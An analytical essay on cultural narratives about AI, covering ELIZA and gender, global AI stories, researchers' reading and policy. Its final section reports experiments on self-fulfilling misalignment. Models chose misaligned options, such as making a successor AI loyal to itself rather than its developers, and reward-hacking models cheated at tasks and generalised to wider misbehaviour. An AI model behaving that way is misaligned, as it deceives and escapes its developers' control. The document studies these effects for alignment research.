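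Similarly, Weizenbaum explained how ELIZA worked so that people would stop finding it magical, yet he gave it a woman's name and wrote about users teaching it. He named it after Eliza Doolittle, the flower seller in *Pygmalion* whom the phonetics professor Higgins trains to pass as a lady.

Dillon's gender critique begins with that choice. In her reading, the weaker party is always female, because the program has a female name when a male programmer controls it but becomes DOCTOR when it talks to an unhappy young woman. Weizenbaum's most famous example of someone fooled by the program was also a woman in a subordinate job, his secretary, who had watched him build it but asked him to leave the room while she typed to it. A plainer explanation for the change of name is that DOCTOR was the script that made ELIZA imitate a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum also called the program "it", not "she".

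The essay is at its best when reading the play. Higgins treats Liza as a thing he has made. He bets on her without asking her, doubts that she has feelings worth bothering about, and soon has her remembering his appointments and finding his belongings, much as a digital assistant might. When he says he will miss her voice, she tells him to play his recordings, because a machine has no feelings to hurt.

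The critic Nicholas Grene sees Pygmalion as Liza's victory over Higgins, her maker. Dillon is less sure, because Liza is still dealing with his gloves, his ties and the ham in her last speech. Dillon draws on the theorist Sylvia Wynter to conclude that society decides who counts as fully human, and that powerful people set the boundary to suit themselves. Weizenbaum named ELIZA after Shaw's heroine but did not take up this point.

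Dillon finds the same pattern in Siri, Alexa and Cortana. Companies gave these assistants female names and voices, while automated advisers on law, money or medicine tend to sound male. In the experiments she cites, users preferred female voices for help and trusted male ones for authority. She welcomes the gender-neutral voices that appeared in 2019 but doubts they solve the problem, because people respond to any artificial voice much as they do to a human one. She wants critics to keep asking what the systems can do and who gains when users treat them as people.

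Hofstadter's list of illusions included the idea that computers make scientific discoveries, which they now do. How much understanding is "warranted" depends on the system, so a critic has to judge each one separately. The other half of the argument, about gender, doesn't depend on what a system can do, because a brilliant assistant with a submissive female manner repeats the stereotype as much as a crude one does.

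In the abstract of a 2019 talk, *The Ineradicable Eliza Effect and Its Dangers*, Dillon had claimed more broadly that the case demonstrates how literary narratives shape the development of technology. Her history shows that Weizenbaum took a name and a metaphor from a play, but not that the play changed how his program worked.

### Stories from other regions

Global AI Narratives (GAIN), the follow-on project led by Dihal, was the programme's attempt to look beyond English-speaking countries. It aimed to learn how different cultures see the risks and benefits of AI, spread stories from underrepresented regions, and connect local scholars with writers and artists. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence planned ten workshops of one or two days, each in a different region outside the UK and North America, for science-fiction scholars, AI researchers, philosophers, anthropologists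 and artists. An early one took place in Tokyo in September 2018, and the total eventually rose to eleven.

Participants in the Cairo workshop of October 2019 spoke in English or Arabic. *Imagining a Future with Intelligent Machines* (Dihal, Hollanek and colleagues, 2021) combines their discussions with a literature review and traces the region's stories of intelligent machines back to the Islamic Golden Age, between the 9th and 14th centuries. Dihal and colleagues found that Western ideas of progress now strongly influence what people hope for from technology, especially in government projects, while start-ups and online communities were more likely to express local hopes. They also found that Islam hardly featured in the wider discussion of AI's effects on society.

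Stories from other regions are not always fairer. People in the Middle East and North Africa also tend to imagine robots as servants, usually as feminised domestic helpers. Educating more women does not necessarily change who builds the technology, either. In Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, women make up 70% of university science students but hold 12% of jobs in science and technology, which supports Collett and Dillon's warning about relying on numbers alone.

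Dihal and colleagues conclude that narratives significantly influence AI in the region, but less explicitly than in the English-speaking world. Finding this influence requires looking at places such as start-ups and futurist forums as well as novels and films. They may be right, but looking this widely makes the claim hard to test, because almost any attitude to technology could count as a sign of a narrative.

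The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence describes Cave and Dihal's *Imagining AI* (2023) as the culmination of GAIN. The book's 25 chapters range from ancient philosophy to government policy. Anton Pervushin writes on evil and funny robots in Soviet science fiction, Edward King on Brazilian Afrofuturism as resistance to algorithmic racism, and Jason Edward Lewis on Indigenous AI. The coverage is uneven, with four chapters on China but only one on South Asia, which discusses the fiction of the film director Satyajit Ray.

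Some stories about AI from outside the West come from people who already have power. Global Voices' *Artificial Intelligence Narratives* (2024), which covers El Salvador, Brazil, Turkey, Sudan and India, describes governments and corporations using narratives about AI to promote their own visions of society. These narratives can make surveillance and automated decisions seem normal or inevitable.

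### The Terminator and Doraemon

The 2018 report contrasts Britain, where the usual image of an intelligent machine is the Terminator, with Japan, where it is Doraemon, a podgy blue robot cat. It also mentions Mighty Atom, known in English as Astro Boy, the friendly hero of a comic that ran from 1952 to 1968. The report says that Japanese stories more often present AI as a friend or tool than as a servant, but it gives no counts.

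A survey of 32 countries by the market research firm Ipsos is consistent with this contrast. In Britain, 62% of people said AI products and services made them nervous and 29% said they were excited, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve*. In Japan, 31% were anxious and 47% were excited, according to PR Times' *45% of Japanese Respondents Say AI Has Significantly Changed Their Daily Lives* (2026).

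Other surveys show less enthusiasm in Japan. In one reported by the news site Parameter, 55% of Japanese respondents were equally excited and concerned about AI and 28% were more concerned than excited, so at most 17% were mainly excited. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan* describes Japanese respondents as pessimistic on several measures, much like people in some Western countries and unlike those elsewhere in Asia. If friendly robots in fiction made people optimistic about AI, one would expect Japan to be among the most optimistic countries in Asia.

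Attitudes can also change faster than the stories a culture tells. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* records that the share of people who thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks rose by 12 percentage points in Germany and 5 in Britain between 2022 and 2025. The Japanese seem less nervous about AI than the British, but none of these surveys shows that fiction is the reason.

### Regional stereotypes and accuracy

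A contrast this broad can become a stereotype. Japan also produced *Ghost in the Shell*, in which an artificial mind hacks into people's brains, and British children grew up with K-9, the loyal robot dog in *Doctor Who*. Specialists make this generalisation too. One of the 25 scholars interviewed about missing AI narratives in 2020 said that fear of robots was a largely Western European preoccupation and that people in Japan didn't share it.

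GAIN's later work is more careful. Dihal and colleagues point out that "Middle East" is a nineteenth-century European label, that the region's countries differ greatly in wealth, and that the themes they identify don't fit every culture there. They also note that much written Arabic is in a literary form that people with little schooling may not understand, which limits whose ideas about the future get into print. Any comparison requires some grouping, but using smaller groups and naming authors makes it less likely that one cartoon character will be taken to represent a whole country.

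A wider range of authors doesn't guarantee more accurate stories. The 2018 report praises *Conceiving Ada*, a 1997 film with a female AI researcher and an AI in the form of a dog and a bird. The researcher uses her software to contact Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century mathematician, which is as unrealistic as a killer robot from the future. Expertise doesn't guarantee accuracy either. One scientist in the 2020 interviews dismissed as "absolute nonsense" the idea that AI could substitute for humans, a judgement that now looks mistaken.

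The best reply is that different people notice different things. One of the scholars had very poor eyesight and longed for self-driving cars, while their partner distrusted them. Others wanted stories about AI in farming, factories and postal sorting, where it affects how people live but doesn't make much of a plot. Another scholar asked who the "we" is in the question of what we want from AI. New storytellers could add questions like these even if their machines were as implausible as Hollywood's. The case for including them then rests on fairness and on the questions they raise, and the programme can't assume that more diverse stories will also correct the public's picture of the technology.

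## Whether stories shape researchers, policy and AI systems

The programme's thesis applies to the people who build and govern AI as well as to the public. In the University of Cambridge feature on the project, Dillon said that fiction "has influenced science as much as science has influenced fiction". Singler said that most AI stories are by and for young white men, and that this "directly influences AI researchers and the research they do". Both claims are causal, but the evidence is much better for some effects than for others.

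### What AI researchers read

Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard (2022), in *What AI researchers read*, interviewed twenty working AI researchers in the UK about what they read for pleasure. They combined the answers with existing evidence and proposed six roles that literature plays in the field. Dillon (2022), in *Tell me what you read (or watch)*, gives examples of each:

- Research focus: someone working on network technology said that William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* made the team think about a cooler interface, though it didn't give them their research ideas.
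- Career choice: one researcher wanted to work on robots because of Isaac Asimov's stories, in which Susan Calvin is an expert on robot minds.
- Community: a major UK research centre named two communal areas after Asimov and Iain M. Banks. One researcher took this as a sign that she ought to read them.
- Communication: researchers use films such as *The Terminator* as examples when they explain their work, or as a starting point for explaining how the science differs.
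- Ethics: one used Andrei Tarkovsky's films to think about minds, and another said *Madame Bovary* had helped to develop an ethical self-awareness.
- Possible futures: Banks's Culture novels and Kim Stanley Robinson's *Mars* trilogy helped people imagine the societies their research might lead to. The lives of the Bloomsbury group served as a model of a world without work.

Dillon is cautious about claims of direct influence, in which someone reads about an invention and then builds it. She says they are rare and often turn out to be apocryphal. Arthur C. Clarke, for example, set out the idea of the communications satellite in a 1945 letter to the magazine *Wireless World*, though people credit his fiction with it. Clarke's fictional space elevator did inspire Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, to spend six months with scientists at a US national laboratory trying unsuccessfully to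 design one.

Twenty interviews can show that these things happen but not how common they are, especially as people who agree to discuss their reading may well read more than their colleagues. People are also unreliable judges of what influenced them. A roboticist who loved Asimov as a child may have read him because they were already interested in robots. And without interviews with other scientists, such as chemists, one can't tell whether AI researchers like science fiction more than scientists in general do.

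The interviews only partly support Singler's claim. They suggest that the stories researchers share are mostly by white Anglo-American men, and Dillon worries that this puts off people who don't know or like those stories. This harm is plausible, but it concerns who feels welcome in a laboratory. It doesn't show that the research would have turned out differently if the researchers had read other books.

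Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard call their study a pilot and ask for larger ones. A convincing follow-up would record what students read before they choose a subject and then track which of them go into AI. Dillon's archival work on Turing also avoids the memory problem, since a document from 1950 doesn't depend on what anyone recalls decades later.

### What officials did with the idea

Most of the evidence about policy comes from the case study that Cambridge wrote for REF 2021. Public funding for universities depends partly on these case studies, so Cambridge had good reason to choose the most flattering examples and testimonials.

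In 2017 Dillon, Dihal and others from the project presented to the House of Lords committee on AI, and the centre sent written evidence that December. The committee's chair called their contribution "revelatory" and said that members had not previously thought about fiction's effect on public perception in this way. The case study also mentions that the committee's 2018 report has a chapter on public understanding of AI, but an inquiry into AI would probably have covered that subject anyway. The chair's remark is better evidence of influence because it describes a change of mind, though the committee accepted the programme's claim without testing it.

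The AI Council, a group of independent experts who advised the UK government, went further and set up a working group on narratives. The council's chair wrote that her contact with the project had directly influenced this decision, and that the research contributed to government policy on AI. She was well placed to know, but she was also sympathetic to the project. She had co-founded CogX, a technology event whose talks and panels drew on the project's work from 2017 to 2020, and she recommended the project's book in her own. The case study doesn't mention anything the working group produced or any policy it changed.

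Dillon also chaired an expert group on underrepresented narratives for a roundtable on AI governance at the 2019 World Government Summit in Dubai. According to Cambridge, the organisers included the topic as a direct result of the team's work.

There is some evidence that fiction reaches official documents. In the University of Cambridge feature, Dihal mentioned a 100-page US Navy report that referred to Asimov's laws of robotics, which she found "slightly terrifying". Asimov invented the laws as a plot device, and his stories depend on the laws not working perfectly. The reference in the report does not make them binding.

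In more practical work for Boeing, Dillon and Olivia Belton, a postdoctoral researcher, first sorted the themes associated with self-flying aircraft in science fiction. They then devised a game in which focus group members made up stories about such aircraft together. According to REF 2021, technical failure, trustworthiness and climate change were central to how the players saw autonomous flight.

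Unlike survey respondents given a list of risks, the players had to come up with their own worries, but the game can't show where those worries came from. Concern about flying's effect on the climate, for instance, surely owes more to aircraft emissions than to science fiction. Boeing said in its testimonial that the findings had helped several groups in the company understand public perceptions and would help with later research, but it didn't name a design or decision that changed.

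Dillon and Belton adapted the work for a UNESCO forum in Paris on 16 December 2019, which drew more than 400 people. UNESCO's head of futures literacy, the skill of thinking about how one imagines the future, called their session "a significant step forward".

This record shows that officials and companies took up the idea that narratives matter, but not that a story, or research about stories, changed a law. Showing that would require something like a bill that ministers rewrote after hearing the evidence, or minutes in which they cited a film as a reason for a decision.

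### Storylistening

The nearest thing to such a case is in *Storylistening*, a commentary by Dillon and Craig (2022) in the *Journal of the British Academy*. They cite Matt Hancock, Britain's health secretary when the Covid-19 pandemic began. The 2011 film *Contagion*, about a deadly virus, helped him see the importance of an early vaccine strategy. Dillon and Craig take this as a sign that stories can be useful to decision-makers, who need a more careful way of using them.

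Storylistening is their proposal for doing so. An expert reviews the stories relevant to a policy question and reports to decision-makers on what they contribute. Dillon and Craig define a story broadly, as a consistent account of causes and effects in some system with agents in it. They give examples for each of the four functions of stories:

1. Points of view: fiction about alien minds may broaden a debate about what counts as intelligence.
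2. Collective identities: science fiction seems to help hold AI researchers together as a group.
3. Models: Jane Austen's novels show the social rules of middle-class life in early nineteenth-century England, though like any model they leave things out, including war and colonialism.
4. Anticipation: Nevil Shute's 1957 novel *On the Beach* explored the consequences of nuclear war, as did the strategist Herman Kahn's calculations of death rates.

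Dillon and Craig deliberately leave out empathy, the benefit people most often claim for fiction. They say there is surprisingly little evidence that reading stories makes people empathise more and then behave better. This makes their theory easier to defend, because it doesn't depend on novels improving anyone's character.

Craig gave an example in a talk with Dillon at the Oxford Martin School (Craig and Dillon 2022). Suppose officials want to know how to govern AI systems that distribute decisions across many organisations, and how these systems will affect jobs. The reviewers would collect science fiction about distributed decision-making, along with stories that people whose jobs are at risk tell about their own prospects. They would use these to identify new ways of organising work and new kinds of company. Officials could then use the results to ask better questions about AI in welfare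 or policing.

In this hypothetical example, the exercise would only produce questions for officials to investigate, so it wouldn't matter much if the technology in the stories was unrealistic. But the officials might get equally good questions with less effort by talking to the workers instead of reading the novels.

Dillon and Craig acknowledge that vivid stories can mislead people. Craig told the Oxford audience that a powerful narrative is "seductive" and that people can place too much confidence in it. The most compelling stories also draw attention away from others. For example, humanoid robots get the attention that distributed systems need.

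They reply that stories already influence people, so it is better to examine them than to pretend they don't. They want officials and the public to learn "narrative literacy", which means taking stories seriously without being too sure what they show. In *Storylistening*, an article responding to questions from the book's launch, Dillon and Craig (2022) add that not all stories are equal and that looking at a single one doesn't count as storylistening. By that standard, Hancock's use of *Contagion* was not storylistening, even if the film was helpful.

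Looking at many stories should reduce the risk of being carried away by one, but it doesn't solve the problem of hindsight. In the Oxford talk, Dillon said that Don DeLillo and other novelists of the 1990s had anticipated the financial fragility that became clear a decade later. Plenty of novelists have also anticipated things that never happened, and an official in 1995 had no easy way to tell which novelists would be right. Dillon and Craig point to literature reviews, close reading and peer review as safeguards of quality. These can make an interpretation of a novel more reliable, but they don't show whether the novel's picture of the future is right.

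The theory also revises the programme's earlier position. Dillon and Craig list several conclusions that people jump to when they see a picture of the Terminator beside a news report on AI. One is that the picture is irrelevant because it is fiction. Another is that it will distort public reasoning by associating AI with killer robots, which is close to what the 2018 report argued. They both helped write that report, but now recommend asking what the picture is doing before deciding that it does harm.

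Storylistening has been tried in practice at least once. The Centre for Science and Policy's *Future uses of space* (2025) describes a project on UK space strategy by Dillon, Craig, Alex Tasker and Elena Violaris, with a steering group that included the European Space Agency and the Government Office for Science. They analysed policy documents and stories about space, held a workshop, and wrote a report for decision-makers on matters such as sovereignty, ownership and dark skies. The centre's account doesn't compare the results with those of a strategy exercise that used no stories, so it's hard to say what the stories added.

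In *From Storytelling and Narrative Persuasion to Storylistening and Narrative Evidence*, Dillon, Craig and Tasker (2026) use this project and one on nuclear policy to distinguish telling stories to persuade people from listening to stories for information. The distinction is useful for AI because companies and campaigners often tell stories about it to persuade people.

### Stories as training data

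In 2018 Dillon also suggested, without experimental evidence, that fiction could influence AI systems more directly. She asked who was "telling AI its narratives", and said that more diverse stories could feed into "the language and data that feeds into actual AI systems". Since then, language models have become the main form of AI. They learn by predicting the next word in huge collections of text, which include much fiction and argument about AI.

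Some researchers worry that a model trained on many descriptions of treacherous AI will behave treacherously when told it is an AI. They call this self-fulfilling misalignment. A misaligned system acts against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or seeking power.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by training four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter language model that differed only in what their training text contained about AI. One used ordinary web text. For another, the researchers replaced about 9% of the documents to remove most discussion of AI, including villains such as HAL 9000. For the other two, they added artificial documents to the ordinary text, such as news articles, research papers, science-fiction passages and film plots. These made up about 1% of the total and showed AI systems behaving badly in one version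 and well in the other.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one, based on the fictional forecast *AI 2027*, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The artificial documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The researchers left the situations in the other 1,503 out of the documents to test whether any effect would carry over to new situations.

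| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, new situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The text about AI that models were trained on clearly affected their answers. Good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to new situations. Extra bad examples had a small effect that didn't carry over, perhaps because ordinary web text already contains so many.

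The filtering result is the most relevant to the 2018 report, because it suggests that existing talk about AI makes models somewhat worse. It can't show how much of this effect comes from fiction, since the filter also removed news, technical discussion and safety researchers' warnings.

Developers normally train a model further to make it helpful and safe. Tice and colleagues did this too, then instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model given good examples chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one given ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model given extra bad examples also did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. But when they added bad examples only near the end of the initial training, some of the harm lasted.

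The models were small by current standards, and the test asked them to choose between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well through a long task. The researchers couldn't afford to repeat the training runs to see how much the results varied by chance. Training on good examples also did not stop models from becoming broadly misaligned when the researchers later trained them on a narrow set of harmful material.

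The researchers also rewrote out-of-copyright fiction to include kind and reliable AI characters, such as a steadfast AI companion for Huckleberry Finn. They produced 5,219 of these stories, and another 28,872 about a virtuous being with an invented name. Both sets were much less effective than the documents about specific dilemmas.

One possible reason is that much of a story is about scenery, plot and other characters. Another is that the more successful documents closely resembled the test, which makes the comparison unfair to fiction. Those documents often showed an AI considering a harmful action and then rejecting it, so they had the conflict that a good story needs. A fairer test would use stories about the same dilemmas.

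Other work suggests that a model may also draw conclusions about its own character from what its training text implies about an action. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic on models that had learned to cheat at tasks to get a high score. The cheating led to wider misbehaviour. Ordinary safety training made the models behave well in conversation, but they still misbehaved when carrying out tasks. Training on documents that broke the association between this kind of cheating and being bad removed the wider misbehaviour.

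These experiments support the mechanism Dillon proposed, in which text about AI changes how AI systems behave. They don't test her main concern, which was prejudice and whose stories get told. A model can be obedient and honest about its goals and still give women and people of colour the stereotyped roles described earlier. The good examples in Tice and colleagues' study also had little effect on broad personality traits such as openness and agreeableness, which is a reason not to assume they would reduce prejudice. Testing Dillon's claim properly would mean training otherwise identical models on fiction by different groups of authors and measuring how the models describe and treat different groups of people.

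Even if such an experiment worked, novelists would probably have little direct effect on AI systems. The main experiment used about 5.5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of artificial documents, equivalent to 55,000 novels at roughly 100,000 tokens each. Adding about a tenth as much text near the end of training gave most of the benefit, but that is still about 5,000 novels, and nobody knows how the amount needed grows with the size of the model. The developers who select the training text and decide how often to repeat it have far more influence than any author.
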